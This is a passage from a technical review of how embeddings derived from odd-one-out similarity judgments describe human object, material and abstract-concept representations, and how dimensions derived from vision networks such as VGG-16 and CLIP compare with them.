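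The hardest requirement for a name is that it predicts the loadings of new images. Testing this on human embeddings takes a lot of work, because a new photograph has no loadings until people have judged it in many triplets. For a network, a researcher can compute loadings from its activations. In the 2025 study, Mahner and colleagues fitted a linear regression from VGG-16's penultimate-layer activations to each dimension of its embedding. The regression explained more than 75% of the variance for every dimension and more than 85% for most, so the team could estimate the loadings of any image.

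They used this in three ways:

1. They applied Grad-CAM, a method that highlights the parts of an image with the most influence on a network's output. The highlighted regions agreed with the labels.
2. They searched for images that maximise a dimension. An image generator, StyleGAN-XL, produced 100,000 random images, and the team took those with the highest predicted loadings and adjusted them to score higher still. The results again agreed with the labels.
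3. They edited photographs, for example by turning a white toilet black, making bottles more curved or changing the background behind a manhole. The predicted loadings mostly rose and fell as the names implied.

The edits are the most convincing of these because they separate properties that normally occur together, changing one while leaving the others nearly the same. But the team gives only a few examples, and a thorough test would edit many images for each name.

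Even so, these methods didn't reveal that VGG-16's animal dimension also has high loadings for some cages and mesh. Searching for images that maximise a dimension covers only its upper end, and a heatmap explains one image at a time. Neither method includes a search for counterexamples, which here would be animals with low loadings and non-animals with high ones.

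## The dimensions found in human judgments of objects

Hebart, Zheng and colleagues found 36 dimensions in 831,960 odd-one-out choices about the THINGS objects (*Predicting human perceived similarity across a wide range of object categories*, 2018) and 49 in 1.46 million choices (*Revealing the multidimensional mental representations of natural objects underlying human similarity judgements*, 2020). The full set of 4.70 million choices gave 66, many of which closely resemble one of the 49. Because the count rises with the amount of data, we can read the three sets of dimensions as increasingly detailed descriptions of the same kind of judgment.

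### Kinds of property

The table groups some of the 49 dimensions by the kind of property they reflect. The examples are everyday objects that have the property.

| Kind of property | Dimension | Examples |
|---|---|---|
| Category | Animal-related | beaver, koala |
| | Food-related | pizza, pretzel |
| | Clothing | turban, bowler hat |
| | Furniture | bench, table |
| | Body parts | leg, navel |
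| Function | Transportation | jet, chariot |
| | Technology | laptop, camera |
| Material | Metallic | tuba, trophy |
| | Wooden | bookshelf, rolling pin |
| Shape | Long and thin | pencil, flagpole |
| | Cylindrical | canister, rolling pin |
| Colour and texture | Red | tomato, lipstick |
| | Fluffy | koala, doormat |

A few dimensions fit none of these groups. For example, "valuable", which applies to a tiara, has more to do with how people regard an object than with what it is or looks like.

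The groups also overlap. Zheng and colleagues note that a material dimension can reflect category membership when most members of a category are made of that material. Many tools are metal, for instance, so people may judge two tools to be similar partly because of their material. A single object also fits several groups. A rolling pin is wooden, cylindrical and used in the kitchen.

Zheng and colleagues predicted each dimension from 5,929 properties that an earlier project had collected from participants, so that they could describe the dimensions without relying on anyone's impression of the pictures. The red dimension depended mostly on "is red", and the material dimensions on properties such as "made of metal" and "made of wood". Across the 49 dimensions, the median correlation between predicted and actual loadings was 0.58 for objects left out of the fit. This is good evidence that the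 dimensions are related to properties people can state, but a correlation of 0.58 explains only about a third of the variance. Some of the rest may be due to properties missing from the list.

The listed properties are less helpful for some of the weaker dimensions. For one of them, no short name covers all the most useful properties, which included being for birthdays, used in church, made of wood, and smooth.

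### A few dimensions for each object

A short list of properties is enough to describe most objects. For example, *Core dimensions of human material perception* fitted SPoSE to photographs of materials and kept 36 dimensions. One photograph of smoke loads mainly on cloudy, bulbous, white and grainy, while a photograph of jade loads mainly on mineral, green and gemstone. They share no main dimension, so the model gives the pair a low similarity.

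The team then tested how many dimensions each image needs. For every image, they set the smallest loading to zero, predicted the choices again, and repeated this until each image had one loading left. Keeping the 5 largest loadings per image preserved about 95% of the model's predictive performance, and keeping 9 preserved about 99%. *How the mind sees the world* reports corresponding numbers of 6 and 11 for the 49 object dimensions.

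So few dimensions are enough because small loadings hardly change a prediction. Suppose a jet has a loading of 1.5 on transportation and 0.1 on red, and another object has a loading of 1 on both. Transportation adds 1.5 to their similarity, which multiplies the exponential of that similarity in the softmax by 4.5. Red adds 0.1, which multiplies it by only 1.1.

The 11 dimensions differ from object to object. A pizza needs the food dimension and a jet needs the transportation dimension, so any fixed set of 11 would leave many objects in the collection with almost no description. The percentages are relative to the full model's performance, not to the noise ceiling.

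Some combinations of dimensions recur across objects. In *How the mind sees the world*, Riesenhuber mentions "artificial", "transportation" and "technology" as one possible combination, and body parts, skin and faces as another. He suggests that small brain regions might each represent one such combination.

### Predicting other judgments

An embedding could predict odd-one-out choices well without capturing much of how people think about objects in other situations. Zheng and colleagues therefore compared their 49 dimensions with 300-dimensional word vectors on six tests.

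| Test | 49 dimensions | Word vectors |
|---|---|---|
| Choices on new triplets | 63.7% | 49.3% |
| Choices among 48 objects from different categories | 59.2% | 42.5% |
| Similarities of the 48 objects (correlation) | 0.90 | 0.39 |
| Assigning objects to 23 categories | 84.6% | 84.6% |
| Typicality (median correlation) | 0.55 | 0.52 |
| Properties that people list (median AUC) | 0.90 | 0.90 |

The dimensions do far better on the first three tests, which use the odd-one-out task. The correlation of 0.90 is the most impressive result, because the training data contained no triplet with more than one of the 48 objects. The model had to predict how similar a beaver is to a tarantula from how people compared each with other objects.

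For the category test, the team used 318 objects from 23 established categories. They assigned each object to the category of the other object with the most similar loadings. This was correct for 84.6% of the objects, far above chance.

An object's typicality is how good an example of its category people consider it to be. A robin, for example, is a more typical bird than a chicken. Zheng and colleagues averaged the loadings of all the objects in a category and took the dot product of each object with this average. They then correlated these dot products with typicality scores they had combined from older studies. Among the nine categories with at least 25 objects, the correlations were highest for weapons (0.69), vehicles (0.67), clothing (0.66), vegetables (0.62) and fruit (0.55). Those for furniture, body parts and tools were between 0.34 and 0.43 and not statistically significant, and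 the correlation for animals was −0.14.

The result for animals is surprising, since "animal-related" is one of the clearest dimensions. One possible reason is that nearly all animals score high on it, so differences in their dot products depend on secondary properties such as colour or size. A clear category dimension therefore doesn't guarantee that the embedding orders the category's members as people would.

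In the last test, the team used the loadings to predict which of 413 objects had each of the 100 most common properties in the property lists. The median AUC was 0.90, where 0.5 is chance. The 49 dimensions did better than the word vectors on a few properties, including "is pink", "is small", "is flat" and "is white". Zheng and colleagues suggest that these properties affect people's choices but are less prominent in text.

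On tests of categories, typicality and listed properties, the dimensions do about as well as word vectors with six times as many numbers. The dimensions therefore contain information people use outside the odd-one-out task, but these tests can't show that they are the right way to divide up that information, because word vectors do similarly well even though their individual numbers are hard to interpret.

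None of the tests measured whether the dimensions are enough to identify an object, although *From fluffy to valuable* (2020), a statement from MPI CBS, the Max Planck institute in Leipzig where Hebart worked, describes the 49 properties as all it takes to recognise almost any object. The materials study comes closer to testing this. A simple classifier learned each of 200 materials from the loadings of two photographs and then had to identify the material in a third. It was right 47% of the time, and the correct material was among its five best guesses 74% of the time, compared with 0.5% and 2.5% by chance. The loadings therefore carry a lot of information about a material, but often not enough to identify it.

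### Nouns instead of photographs

A photograph shows an object's colour and texture whether or not these matter to how people think about it. In *Comparing the Multidimensional Mental Representations of Object Images and Object Nouns*, Stoinski, Zhuang and colleagues (2025) removed this information by using words in the odd-one-out task. They obtained 50 dimensions from more than 1.3 million choices about 1,388 object nouns. These dimensions captured 94% of the explainable variance in held-out choices.

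The similarities based on nouns correlated at 0.83 with those based on the earlier 49 image dimensions. Many semantic dimensions appeared in both embeddings. The noun embedding had only a few visual dimensions, all related to shape, and none for colour or texture.

Participants who read the word "tomato" presumably knew that tomatoes are red, but they seem to have made little use of such knowledge when choosing. The red dimension therefore describes how people compare pictures of objects better than how they compare the ideas of those objects. Dimensions for animals, food and other broad categories are more likely to be general, because they appear with both pictures and words.

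### Materials

*Core dimensions of human material perception* tested whether the method also works for substances such as wool, oil and granite. The team started from the same 8,671 concrete nouns as THINGS, selected 200 materials, and found three close-up photographs of each. On each trial, participants saw a reference photograph and chose which of two others was more similar to it. The 5,038 participants made 1.87 million choices.

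The 36 dimensions include categories ("metallic", "wood"), physical properties ("viscous", "brittle"), textures ("grainy", "spongy") and shapes ("thin", "round"). Several concern colour, including one for turquoise that applies to only a few images. Earlier experiments on materials focused on properties that researchers chose in advance, such as glossiness and roughness, and largely ignored others that emerged here, including "crystalline" and "hot".

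The model predicted 71.86% of held-out choices. Guessing between the two options would give 50%, and the noise ceiling was 73.84%, so the model achieved 92% of the possible improvement over guessing. Its similarities correlated at 0.90 with independent measurements for 60 of the images, the same correlation as for the 48 objects.

Appearance probably mattered more for the photographs of materials than for those of objects. Similarities between the materials' names, calculated from word vectors, explained only 11% of the variance in people's judgments. The close-up views may have contributed, since they leave out the surroundings and most of the object, removing many clues to what a material is used for.

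### Abstract words

Abstract words such as "love" and "justice" refer to things that have no appearance. In *Exploring the representational space of abstract concepts*, Persichetti, Shao and colleagues (2023) collected 396,368 odd-one-out choices about 378 abstract words and fitted VICE to them from 20 random starts. Fourteen dimensions appeared in at least 15 of the 20 fits.

The model correctly predicted between 61.5% and 62.5% of choices, where the best possible accuracy was 69%. Persichetti and colleagues describe this as about 90% of the best possible accuracy, but that figure includes the accuracy expected from guessing. Guessing would be right one third of the time, and the model achieved 79% to 82% of the possible improvement over that level, compared with 89% for the 49 object dimensions.

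Abstract words may depend more on context, so a fixed list of properties would describe them less well. A shortage of data is not an obvious explanation, because each pair of words appeared in about 17 trials on average, twice as many as each pair of objects in the larger THINGS set.

*Taxonomic structure in a set of abstract concepts* (Persichetti, Shao and colleagues, 2024) gives some idea of how people organise abstract words. The experiment used 50 abstract nouns, few enough to collect an answer for all 19,600 triplets. The researchers ran it twice with different participants, and the two similarity matrices correlated at 0.91. A clustering procedure then placed 39 of the nouns in five groups: positive emotions, negative emotions, quantities, thinking and social life. The other 11 belonged to no group. Unlike dimensions, these groups don't allow a word to belong partially.

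The team also checked whether people use the groups without deliberating. Participants saw a word very briefly, then a second word a quarter of a second after the first appeared, and had to decide whether the second was abstract or concrete. They responded faster when both words came from the same group. The effect was about as large as for pairs of concrete nouns from the same category, such as two tools. This evidence is useful because participants in the odd-one-out task have unlimited time and could invent a reason for grouping three words that they would never use otherwise.

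### Whose judgments the dimensions describe

Workers in the United States on Amazon Mechanical Turk, an online marketplace for small tasks, judged the THINGS objects. Of the 12,340 participants in the larger dataset, 6,619 reported being female and 4,400 male. The average age was 37 among those who reported it, but more than 5,000 did not. The list of objects also came from American English nouns, and Hebart and colleagues acknowledge that this may bias the results.

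In *Age-Related Differences in Object-Similarity Judgment*, McKnight (2022) compared about 1.02 million THINGS choices made by 25- to 35-year-olds with about 708,000 made by 50- to 60-year-olds. McKnight kept the 49 dimensions fixed and estimated how much weight each age group gave to each one.

This design can detect that older adults care more about, say, whether things are metallic, but it can't detect a property that only one age group uses, because the dimensions came from choices pooled across ages. McKnight also estimated the weights one at a time, since the dimensions correlate with one another, so a difference on one dimension can partly reflect a difference on a related one. People of different ages also grew up at different times, so a difference between the groups may not be an effect of ageing.

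McKnight's second experiment compared adults with six-year-olds on two ways of relating objects. Objects are related taxonomically when they share features, as a dog and a bear share fur and paws, and thematically when they occur in the same situations, as a dog and a bone do. Earlier research had found that children in their first year of school preferred thematic relations and that children about four years older preferred taxonomic ones. McKnight's results weakly support this shift.

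If young children rely more on thematic relations, dimensions derived from adults' judgments may describe children's judgments poorly. A dog and a bone share few properties, so an embedding that adds up shared properties could represent their connection only with a dimension such as "pet-related". None of these studies compares people from different cultures, or experts with beginners. A botanist might well separate plants that most participants treat as alike, but choices pooled across thousands of people would barely reflect that distinction.

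### How the pictures limit the dimensions

The THINGS trials used only one photograph of each object, and the materials study suggests how much the choice of photograph could matter. It used three photographs of each material. Two photographs of the same material had an average similarity of 0.84, compared with 0.50 for different materials. For brick, straw and lava, the similarity within the material was 0.97, so almost any photograph would represent the material well. For fleece, feather and onyx, it was between 0.60 and 0.63, not far above the average for different materials.

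Objects probably vary less than this, since people can identify most of them by shape, whatever their colour. But the visual dimensions will probably still transfer less well than the semantic ones when researchers apply the loadings to other photographs of the same object.

The choice of objects also determines which dimensions can appear. The materials study left out food because it was too varied and hard to define. According to the paper, including it would probably have added dimensions. THINGS contains no places or imaginary creatures, so its embeddings can't have a dimension specific to either.

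Within these limits, moderate changes to the collection make little difference. When the materials team removed a random 18% of the materials and refitted the model, the correlations between matching dimensions fell by only 0.07 on average. They then removed 36 metals and stones, which were especially numerous, and got much the same result, although dimensions such as "metallic" became slightly less stable. This was a mild test because about 20 metals and stones remained. Removing all of them would presumably have eliminated the metallic dimension.

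The makeup of a collection affects how prominent a dimension is more than whether it appears at all. "Mineral" applied to almost all of the 600 material photographs to some degree, which the team attributes partly to how many minerals have their own names in English. With fewer minerals in the set, the dimension remained but became less prominent. Similarly, the prominence of "animal-related" in the THINGS embeddings depends partly on how many kinds of animal have everyday names in American English.

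## Deriving dimensions from a vision network

Human dimensions come from choices, so a direct comparison with a neural network needs choices from the network as well. Mahner and colleagues (2025) used VGG-16, an image classifier trained on ImageNet, a large collection of labelled photographs. For each of 20 million triplets of photographs, they worked out which one the network would pick as the odd one out, then fitted VICE to the results as they had for people. They chose VGG-16 because neuroscientists already use it widely and earlier work had found that it agrees well with human behaviour and brain activity.

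### From activations to choices

The procedure has six steps:

1. Run 24,102 photographs through the network, 13 for each of the 1,854 THINGS objects, and record the 4,096 activations of the penultimate layer for each one.
2. Set any negative activations to zero.
3. Draw three photographs at random and compute the dot product of the activations for each of the three pairs.
4. Keep the pair with the largest dot product together, and record the remaining photograph as the odd one out.
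5. Repeat this for 20 million random triplets.
6. Fit VICE to the recorded choices.

If **z**<sub>x</sub> is the list of activations for photograph *x*, the pair that stays together in the triplet *i*, *j*, *k* is

$$\{a,b\} = \underset{(x,y)\,\in\,\{(i,j),\,(i,k),\,(j,k)\}}{\arg\max}\; \mathbf{z}_x^{\top}\mathbf{z}_y$$

Suppose the dot products are 30 for dog and cow, 14 for cow and car, and 12 for dog and car. The car is the odd one out, and would still be if the value for dog and cow were only 15. A single choice therefore shows which pair is most similar but not by how much. Choices across many triplets do reflect the sizes of the dot products, because a pair with a very large one is the most similar pair alongside almost any third photograph, while a pair with a moderate one is the most similar only when the third photograph is unlike both.

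The sample of 20 million triplets covers less than a thousandth of one percent of the roughly 2.3 trillion possible triplets of 24,102 photographs. Most pairs of photographs never appear together, since there are 290 million pairs and the sample contains only 60 million comparisons of a pair. But each photograph appears in about 2,500 triplets, which is a lot of evidence for estimating its loadings on a few dozen dimensions. In the human data, each object appears in about 7,600 triplets.

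The conservative formula in *VICE* requires 136 million choices for this many photographs and 70 dimensions. The team had 15% of that number for the network and 46% of the corresponding number for people. The quality of the fit suggests that the shortfall did little harm to the similarities, though it could have made some dimensions less certain.

Fitting started from 150 random dimensions and left 70 for VGG-16 and 68 for people. The closeness of the two numbers means little, because the network made more choices than people did and its choices contained no noise.

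The team measured how much each embedding captures by converting its loadings back into a similarity matrix and comparing that matrix with a reference. The 70 dimensions captured 84.03% of the variance in VGG-16's similarities, and the 68 dimensions captured 82.85% of the variance in people's.

VGG-16's 70 dimensions captured 84.03% of the variance in the similarities computed from the network's original activations. Those similarities have no measurement noise, so a model could in principle explain all of their variance. The human embedding was tested against a complete set of measurements for 48 objects. These measurements are noisy, and the embedding captured 91.20% of the variance that any model could explain. By this standard the human embedding is more complete, but the tests differ enough that the gap could partly reflect the choice of 48 objects.

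SRF, which Mahner and colleagues applied to CLIP in 2026, doesn't need simulated choices. But simulating choices still has the advantage of producing the same kind of data from the network as from people.

### What the network's dimensions look like

Many of VGG-16's dimensions resemble those derived from human choices. Some are semantic, such as food, technology, the home and fire. Others are visual, such as white, round, green, transparent and stringy. Others combine the two, such as one that people labelled both "green" and "organic".

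Several dimensions concern basic shapes, such as round, box-like and tube-like. Earlier experiments had found that networks trained on ImageNet tend to classify by texture when texture and shape conflict. Mahner and colleagues take the shape dimensions as support for other work showing that such networks do represent shape, even if this isn't obvious from their classifications.

In *Does AI perceive and make sense of the world the same way*, a Max Planck Society press release about the study, Hebart says the network's dimensions looked very similar to the human ones at first, and the important differences appeared only on closer comparison.

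### The visual bias

The human and VGG-16 dimensions differ mainly in their balance between meaning and appearance. The two expert raters judged most of the human dimensions to be semantic and only a few to be mixed, whereas most of VGG-16's dimensions were visual or mixed. Mahner and colleagues call this a visual bias. The paper charts the shares of semantic, mixed and visual dimensions but does not print the percentages, so the direction of the difference is easier to cite than its size.

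The apparent size of the bias depends partly on how we count mixed dimensions. Suppose a network had 30% semantic, 40% mixed and 30% visual dimensions. We could say that 70% of its dimensions are visual or mixed, or that 70% are semantic or mixed. The grouping "visual or mixed" is informative in this comparison because the human embedding has few dimensions of either kind. Researchers who claim that a network gives too little weight to meaning should report the purely visual and purely semantic shares separately.

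The network's dimensions were also harder to interpret. In the preprint's supplement, Mahner and colleagues calculated that uninterpretable dimensions accounted for 3.83% of the variance in the human embedding and 8.02% in VGG-16's. Both shares are small, so even if all of VGG-16's uninterpretable dimensions turned out to be semantic, the overall balance would hardly change.

### Other networks and earlier layers

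A bias found in one network could be specific to that network, so the team repeated the analysis with four others and gave the raters the resulting dimensions too.

| Network | First published | What it learned to do |
|---|---|---|
| VGG-16 | 2014 | Sort photographs into categories |
| ResNet50 | 2015 | Sort photographs into categories |
| DenseNet | 2016 | Sort photographs into categories |
| BarlowTwins-ResNet50 | 2021 | Produce matching outputs for two altered versions of the same photograph |
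| CLIP | 2021 | Match photographs with their captions |

All five networks had a larger proportion of visual and mixed dimensions than people did. The two versions of ResNet50 share an architecture, but only one learned from category labels. Both showed this bias, so labels are not necessary for it.

CLIP had a smaller visual bias than the other networks, but it still had one. We might have expected it to organise images mainly by meaning, because it learns from captions that describe what is in a picture. Mahner and colleagues conclude that training on classification can't fully explain the visual bias. They suggest that training on images and text together, or on larger and more varied data, may reduce it. CLIP differs from VGG-16 in both respects, so we can't tell from this comparison which of them matters.

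The team also examined three earlier stages of VGG-16, near the beginning, middle and end of its convolutional layers. These layers apply the same small filters at every position in an image, so each filter produces a separate activation for each position. The team averaged each filter's activations over all positions, simulated choices from the averages, and fitted new embeddings. The visual bias was stronger at all three stages than in the penultimate layer.

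We would expect this if the network gradually builds categories out of visual features. But the averaging may exaggerate the effect, because it removes information about where things are in the image. This probably obscures the arrangement of an object's parts more than its colour or texture, so an early layer could represent whole objects more than it appears to.

### A check that needs no raters

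To check the bias without raters, the team also used word embeddings to predict the loadings on the networks' dimensions. A network with a visual bias should have more dimensions that the embeddings predict poorly.

Mahner and colleagues give two accounts of the text-based check that are hard to reconcile. In the published article, they write that the text-based measure showed a similar pattern of visual bias, but in the preprint's supplement they describe a "very similar semantic bias" across people and networks. The two passages may refer to different aspects of the analysis. Until that is clear, the check is only weak evidence for a difference between people and networks.

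Some support comes from *Feature-based principles of category selectivity in human visual cortex*, a conference abstract. The researchers started with dimensions derived from human behaviour and tried to predict category selectivity, which is how strongly the brain and several networks respond to one category, such as faces, compared with others. A small set of mainly semantic dimensions was enough to predict selectivity in high-level visual cortex. In the networks, the best explanation used a larger set of mostly visual dimensions.

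That analysis used the same human-derived dimensions for brains and networks, so it avoids the problem of rating a separate list for each network. But it measures something narrower than similarity, since two systems could respond to the same categories for different reasons and still agree on which objects are alike.

### Testing what drives a dimension

To find out what causes high loadings, Mahner and colleagues used their regression, which can predict the loadings of any new image from VGG-16's activations. It penalizes squared weights to keep them small. Its accuracy is expected, because the dimensions came from dot products of the same activations. But for the dimensions it predicted worst, up to a quarter of the variance remained unexplained, so a small change in a predicted loading could be a regression error.

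The team tested the dimensions with heatmaps, generated images and edited photographs. They made the heatmaps with Grad-CAM, which is normally used to explain why a classifier preferred one category. Here, they used it to calculate how much a dimension's predicted loading would change if each activation in the network changed slightly, and combined these values into a map of the image. In photographs of several things, the map can show whether a dimension responds to the object or to its surroundings.

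StyleGAN-XL, the image generator, turns a list of numbers called a latent code into a picture. To find pictures that maximise a dimension, the team started from the best of its random codes and improved each code **v** in small steps to minimise

$$L(\mathbf{v}) = -\alpha\,\hat{y}_j - \beta \log p(\hat{y}_j \mid \mathbf{z})$$

Here *ŷ<sub>j</sub>* is the predicted loading on dimension *j*, and **z** is the list of VGG-16's activations for the generated picture. The *α* term rewards a high loading on the chosen dimension, and the *β* term rewards a higher loading on that dimension than on the others. Without the *β* term, a search for "green" might produce a fluffy green toy that scores just as high on "fluffy". The search changes only the latent code and keeps the generator, VGG-16 and the regression fixed.

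A generator helps because changing pixels freely often produces patterns that activate a network but look like noise to people. It also limits the search, since a dimension might respond most strongly to something that StyleGAN-XL can't generate.

The results of all three tests, including the edits to colour, shape and background, largely agreed with the labels, but the tests covered only VGG-16. Establishing that its animal-related dimension responds to the same animals as the human one requires comparing the two sets of loadings directly.

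### How fair the comparison is

The evidence for the visual bias comes from the judgments of three raters from the laboratory. They didn't know where each dimension came from, but they may sometimes have been able to guess, because only the network embeddings covered several photographs of the same object. A grid showing two photographs of the same piano, for instance, could not have come from people's choices.

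In a 2026 study of 162 networks, which used online raters, Mahner and colleagues found that the dimensions most widely shared between networks were mostly semantic or mixed. This is compatible with the visual bias reported in the 2025 study, because the 2026 raters judged only network dimensions and the 2025 study counted mixed dimensions towards the bias. But the finding makes it too simple to say that networks mostly represent what objects look like.

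The network's choices also lack the noise of human ones. If two pairs have dot products of 20.1 and 20.0, the simulated participant always keeps the 20.1 pair together, whereas people would probably split almost evenly on such a close choice. VICE can therefore detect weaker properties in the network's data than in the same amount of human data. If those weak properties are mostly visual, they would add visual dimensions that have little influence on the network's similarities. One remedy would be to sample the network's choices from softmax probabilities, scaled so that the choices are about as consistent as people's.

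The image sets also differed in size, with people judging one photograph of each object and the network judging 13. Mahner and colleagues used the larger set because a network can process any number of images, and more images give a more precise estimate. But the larger set could favour visual dimensions. The half-dozen items that VICE requires for a dimension are 0.3% of the human set but only 0.025% of the network's, so a visual detail that appears in a few photographs, such as a particular kind of background, could more easily qualify as a dimension.

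Direct comparisons between photographs of the same object are unlikely to be the problem, because they occur in only about one random triplet in 670, or roughly 30,000 of the 20 million. The most informative check would be to fit the network's embedding to the same 1,854 photographs that people saw, using the same number of choices.

The dot product also depends on how strong an image's activations are overall. Suppose three images have activations of (1, 0), (1, 0.1) and (3, 3). The first two have almost the same pattern, so cosine similarity would pair them. But their dot product is only 1, while the second and third images have a dot product of 3.3 because the third image's activations are so large, so the simulated participant would pick the first image as the odd one out.

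Using dot products makes sense because VICE computes similarity from the loadings in the same way. But a researcher who finds a visual bias with dot products should check whether it also appears with cosine similarity. The study of 162 networks calculated similarity from distances, so its results don't depend on the choice between dot products and cosine similarity.

People also receive instructions, while the network doesn't. Participants in the THINGS experiments had to focus on the object, which may have led them to ignore backgrounds and perhaps to think about what the object was. Nothing directs the dot product towards the object, so a white background can count as much as a white vase. Mahner and colleagues tested the effect of instructions in a separate experiment with 300 triplets and 713 people, but in the published article they still call for further work on how instructions affect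 alignment. The present comparison is between people's choices under one set of instructions and what the network's activations contain by default. It doesn't show how much people would rely on visual properties if an experimenter asked them to compare appearances.

A more fundamental objection is that human vision may have a visual bias of its own. People recognise an object within a fraction of a second, and the early processing that makes this possible may rely mainly on visual features. VGG-16 might then resemble this processing quite well, and differ from people only because similarity judgments also draw on knowledge about objects. Mahner and colleagues accept that this is an open question, but reply that the networks would still fail to capture the mental representations people use when judging similarity. That reply is convincing if the conclusion is limited to similarity judgments.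 It would not justify saying that the network recognises objects in a way that people don't.

The study found that five image networks gave more weight to appearance than people did. The networks date from 2014 (VGG-16) to 2021, so even the newest are old by the standards of 2026. CLIP's smaller bias is a reason not to assume that later models, which learn from much more text and many more images, have it to the same degree. The Max Planck Society press release describes the bias more broadly than the study supports, as a property of artificial intelligence in general, and links it to how far we can trust such systems.

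## Finding which dimensions drive agreement and disagreement

Mahner and colleagues used the fitted embeddings to build one similarity matrix for people and one for VGG-16. Each cell holds the predicted probability that two objects stay together, averaged over all possible third objects. The two matrices correlate at 0.55, so the network's similarities account for about 30% of the variation in people's (0.55² ≈ 0.30). Two systems could reach this correlation by agreeing closely on a few properties and not at all on the rest, or by agreeing loosely on nearly all of them.

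Some algebra shows how the dimensions produce such a score. Suppose the similarities were plain dot products, with *h<sub>ia</sub>* as object *i*'s loading on human dimension *a* and *n<sub>ib</sub>* as its loading on network dimension *b*. Multiplying the two similarity matrices cell by cell and adding up the products gives

$$\sum_{i,j} S^{\text{human}}_{ij}\,S^{\text{network}}_{ij} \;=\; \sum_{a}\sum_{b}\Big(\sum_i h_{ia}\,n_{ib}\Big)^2$$

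The total is the sum of 4,760 squared overlaps, one for each pairing of a human dimension with a network dimension (68 × 70). The correlation of 0.55 doesn't split into terms this simply, because its matrices contain averaged probabilities and a correlation subtracts the mean. But the formula shows that a broad dimension with a mediocre counterpart can contribute more than a narrow one with an excellent counterpart, and that many weak overlaps can add up.

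### Matching the dimensions

Mahner and colleagues correlated every human dimension with every network dimension across objects and paired each human dimension with its best match. They did this twice, first allowing several human dimensions to share the same network dimension and then not allowing it. They then sorted the pairs from highest to lowest correlation. A few pairs had correlations of up to 0.80, and the correlations declined gradually across the rest.

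Two systems can have a correlation of 0.80 and still disagree about many objects. Suppose a property either applies to an object or doesn't, and each system applies it to 200 of the 1,854 objects. At a correlation of 0.80, both systems would apply the property to about 164 of the same objects, and each would apply it to about 36 that the other leaves out. At 0.50, they would share only about 111.

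The best-matched pairs of human and network dimensions barely reach the level of agreement that *VICE* requires between repeated fits to the same choices. Most of the human dimensions met that requirement when the model was refit.

When each network dimension can be matched only once, the results depend on how the researcher assigns partners. Suppose human dimension A correlates at 0.8 with network dimension X and at 0.7 with Y, while human dimension B correlates at 0.7 with X and at 0.1 with Y. If the researcher takes the best pair first, A gets X, which leaves B with Y and seemingly no counterpart. The Hungarian algorithm maximises the total correlation, so it pairs A with Y and B with X, both at 0.7. A claim that a human dimension is missing from a network should therefore hold under both kinds of assignment, and also when partners can be reused.

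### How many dimensions the agreement needs

Mahner and colleagues tested whether a few good matches produce most of the overall agreement. They ranked the network's dimensions by how well each matched a human dimension, computed a similarity matrix from the best one alone, and correlated it with the human matrix. They then added the other dimensions one at a time, in ranked order, and repeated the comparison after each addition. They needed 40 dimensions to reach 95% of the explained variance.

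The 95% must be relative to what the whole network embedding achieves, because all 70 dimensions together explain only about 30% of the variation in the human matrix. The first 40 dimensions give a correlation of about 0.54, and the other 30 raise it to 0.55.

The score for agreement between people and VGG-16 therefore reflects more than a few clear dimensions that both have, say, for animals, food and vehicles. If the few best-matched dimensions were enough, the curve would have levelled off after them.

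Fewer than 40 dimensions might reach 95% if they were added in a different order, because this ranking puts well-matched dimensions first, however little they contribute. A very well-matched dimension that applies to only 20 objects would come early and hardly change the matrix, while a broad dimension with a moderate match might come thirtieth and change it a lot. To look for the smallest sufficient set, a researcher could repeatedly add the remaining dimension that raises the correlation most, then check the selected set on objects not used in the selection.

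There is good evidence that how well a dimension matches is separate from how much it contributes, although this evidence comes from comparing networks with one another. In a 2026 study of 162 networks, Mahner and colleagues removed each of a network's dimensions in turn and measured how much worse the remaining ones reproduced the network's similarity matrix. Within a network, this loss had a median correlation of only 0.08 with how consistently the dimension reappeared in other networks.

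### Images on which a matched pair disagrees

The correlation between two matched dimensions doesn't show on which objects they differ, so Mahner and colleagues looked at three groups of images for each pair: those with high loadings on both dimensions, those high on the human dimension but low on the network's, and those with the reverse pattern. Loadings from the two embeddings may be on different scales, so anyone repeating this should compare an image's rank on each dimension, not its raw loadings.

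The images with high loadings on both dimensions mostly matched the dimensions' names. The other two groups showed clear differences between the human and network dimensions, even in highly correlated pairs. Animals consistently had high loadings on the human animal-related dimension, including some that scored very low on the network's counterpart. The network's dimension was also high for things that aren't animals, such as natural objects, cages and mesh. Similarly, the human string-related dimension was limited to string-like things, while the network's included other objects. Mahner and colleagues suggest that the network's string-related dimension may respond to thin, curvy objects or to some particular image property.

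One possible explanation for the cages and mesh is that many photographs of animals in VGG-16's training set show them behind bars or wire. Another is that the dimension responds to fine repetitive texture, which fur, scales and mesh all have. If the texture matters, a close-up of knitted wool should score high, and a smooth-skinned animal such as a dolphin should score low even behind bars. This is easy to test because the regression from activations to loadings can score new images.

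Diverging images are better for suggesting explanations than for measuring disagreement, because the researcher picks the most extreme cases. Even two fits to the same human choices would score some objects differently. A fair comparison would count how many of the top 100 objects on one dimension score near zero on the paired dimension, then repeat the count for two human embeddings fitted to separate halves of the data. Only the amount by which the first count exceeds the second reflects a difference between people and the network.

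A low loading on one dimension also doesn't mean that the network lacks the information. An animal with a low loading on the network's animal dimension may load on a dimension for birds or fur instead, so it's worth checking its other loadings before concluding that the network fails to group it with other animals.

### Removing one dimension from a choice

A difference between two dimensions matters for behaviour only if it affects choices. To measure a dimension's effect on choices, Mahner and colleagues removed one dimension at a time from an embedding and recorded how the predicted probability of the odd one out in a triplet changed. They call this change the dimension's relevance score for that triplet. Here is the test on the made-up triplet of a cat, a lobster and a fire engine, where the cat and lobster share the animal dimension and the lobster and fire engine share redness.

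| Dimension removed | Fire engine is odd one out | Cat is odd one out | Lobster is odd one out |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.67 | 0.27 | 0.06 |
| Animal-related | 0.15 | 0.69 | 0.15 |
| Tool-related | 0.67 | 0.27 | 0.06 |
| Red | 0.85 | 0.08 | 0.08 |

Removing the animal dimension lowers the fire engine's probability by about 0.5 and makes the cat the most likely choice, so this dimension was the main reason for the prediction. Removing the red dimension raises the fire engine's probability from 0.67 to 0.85, because red is the only dimension the fire engine shares with the lobster. Removing the tool dimension has no effect, since only the fire engine loads on it.

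Mahner and colleagues applied the test to 10 million random triplets. For each triplet, they found the most relevant dimension in the human embedding and the most relevant one in the network's embedding, and noted whether raters had called each dimension semantic, visual, mixed or unclear. The most relevant dimension in the human embedding was usually semantic. In VGG-16's embedding, visual and mixed dimensions were more relevant.

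This test counts a dimension once for every triplet in which it has the largest effect, so dimensions that determine more choices get more weight. The contrast was stronger than in a simple count, which weights all dimensions equally, and the human preference for semantic dimensions grew. The semantic dimensions in the human embedding evidently determine more choices than their number alone would suggest. Visual dimensions still mattered for some human choices.

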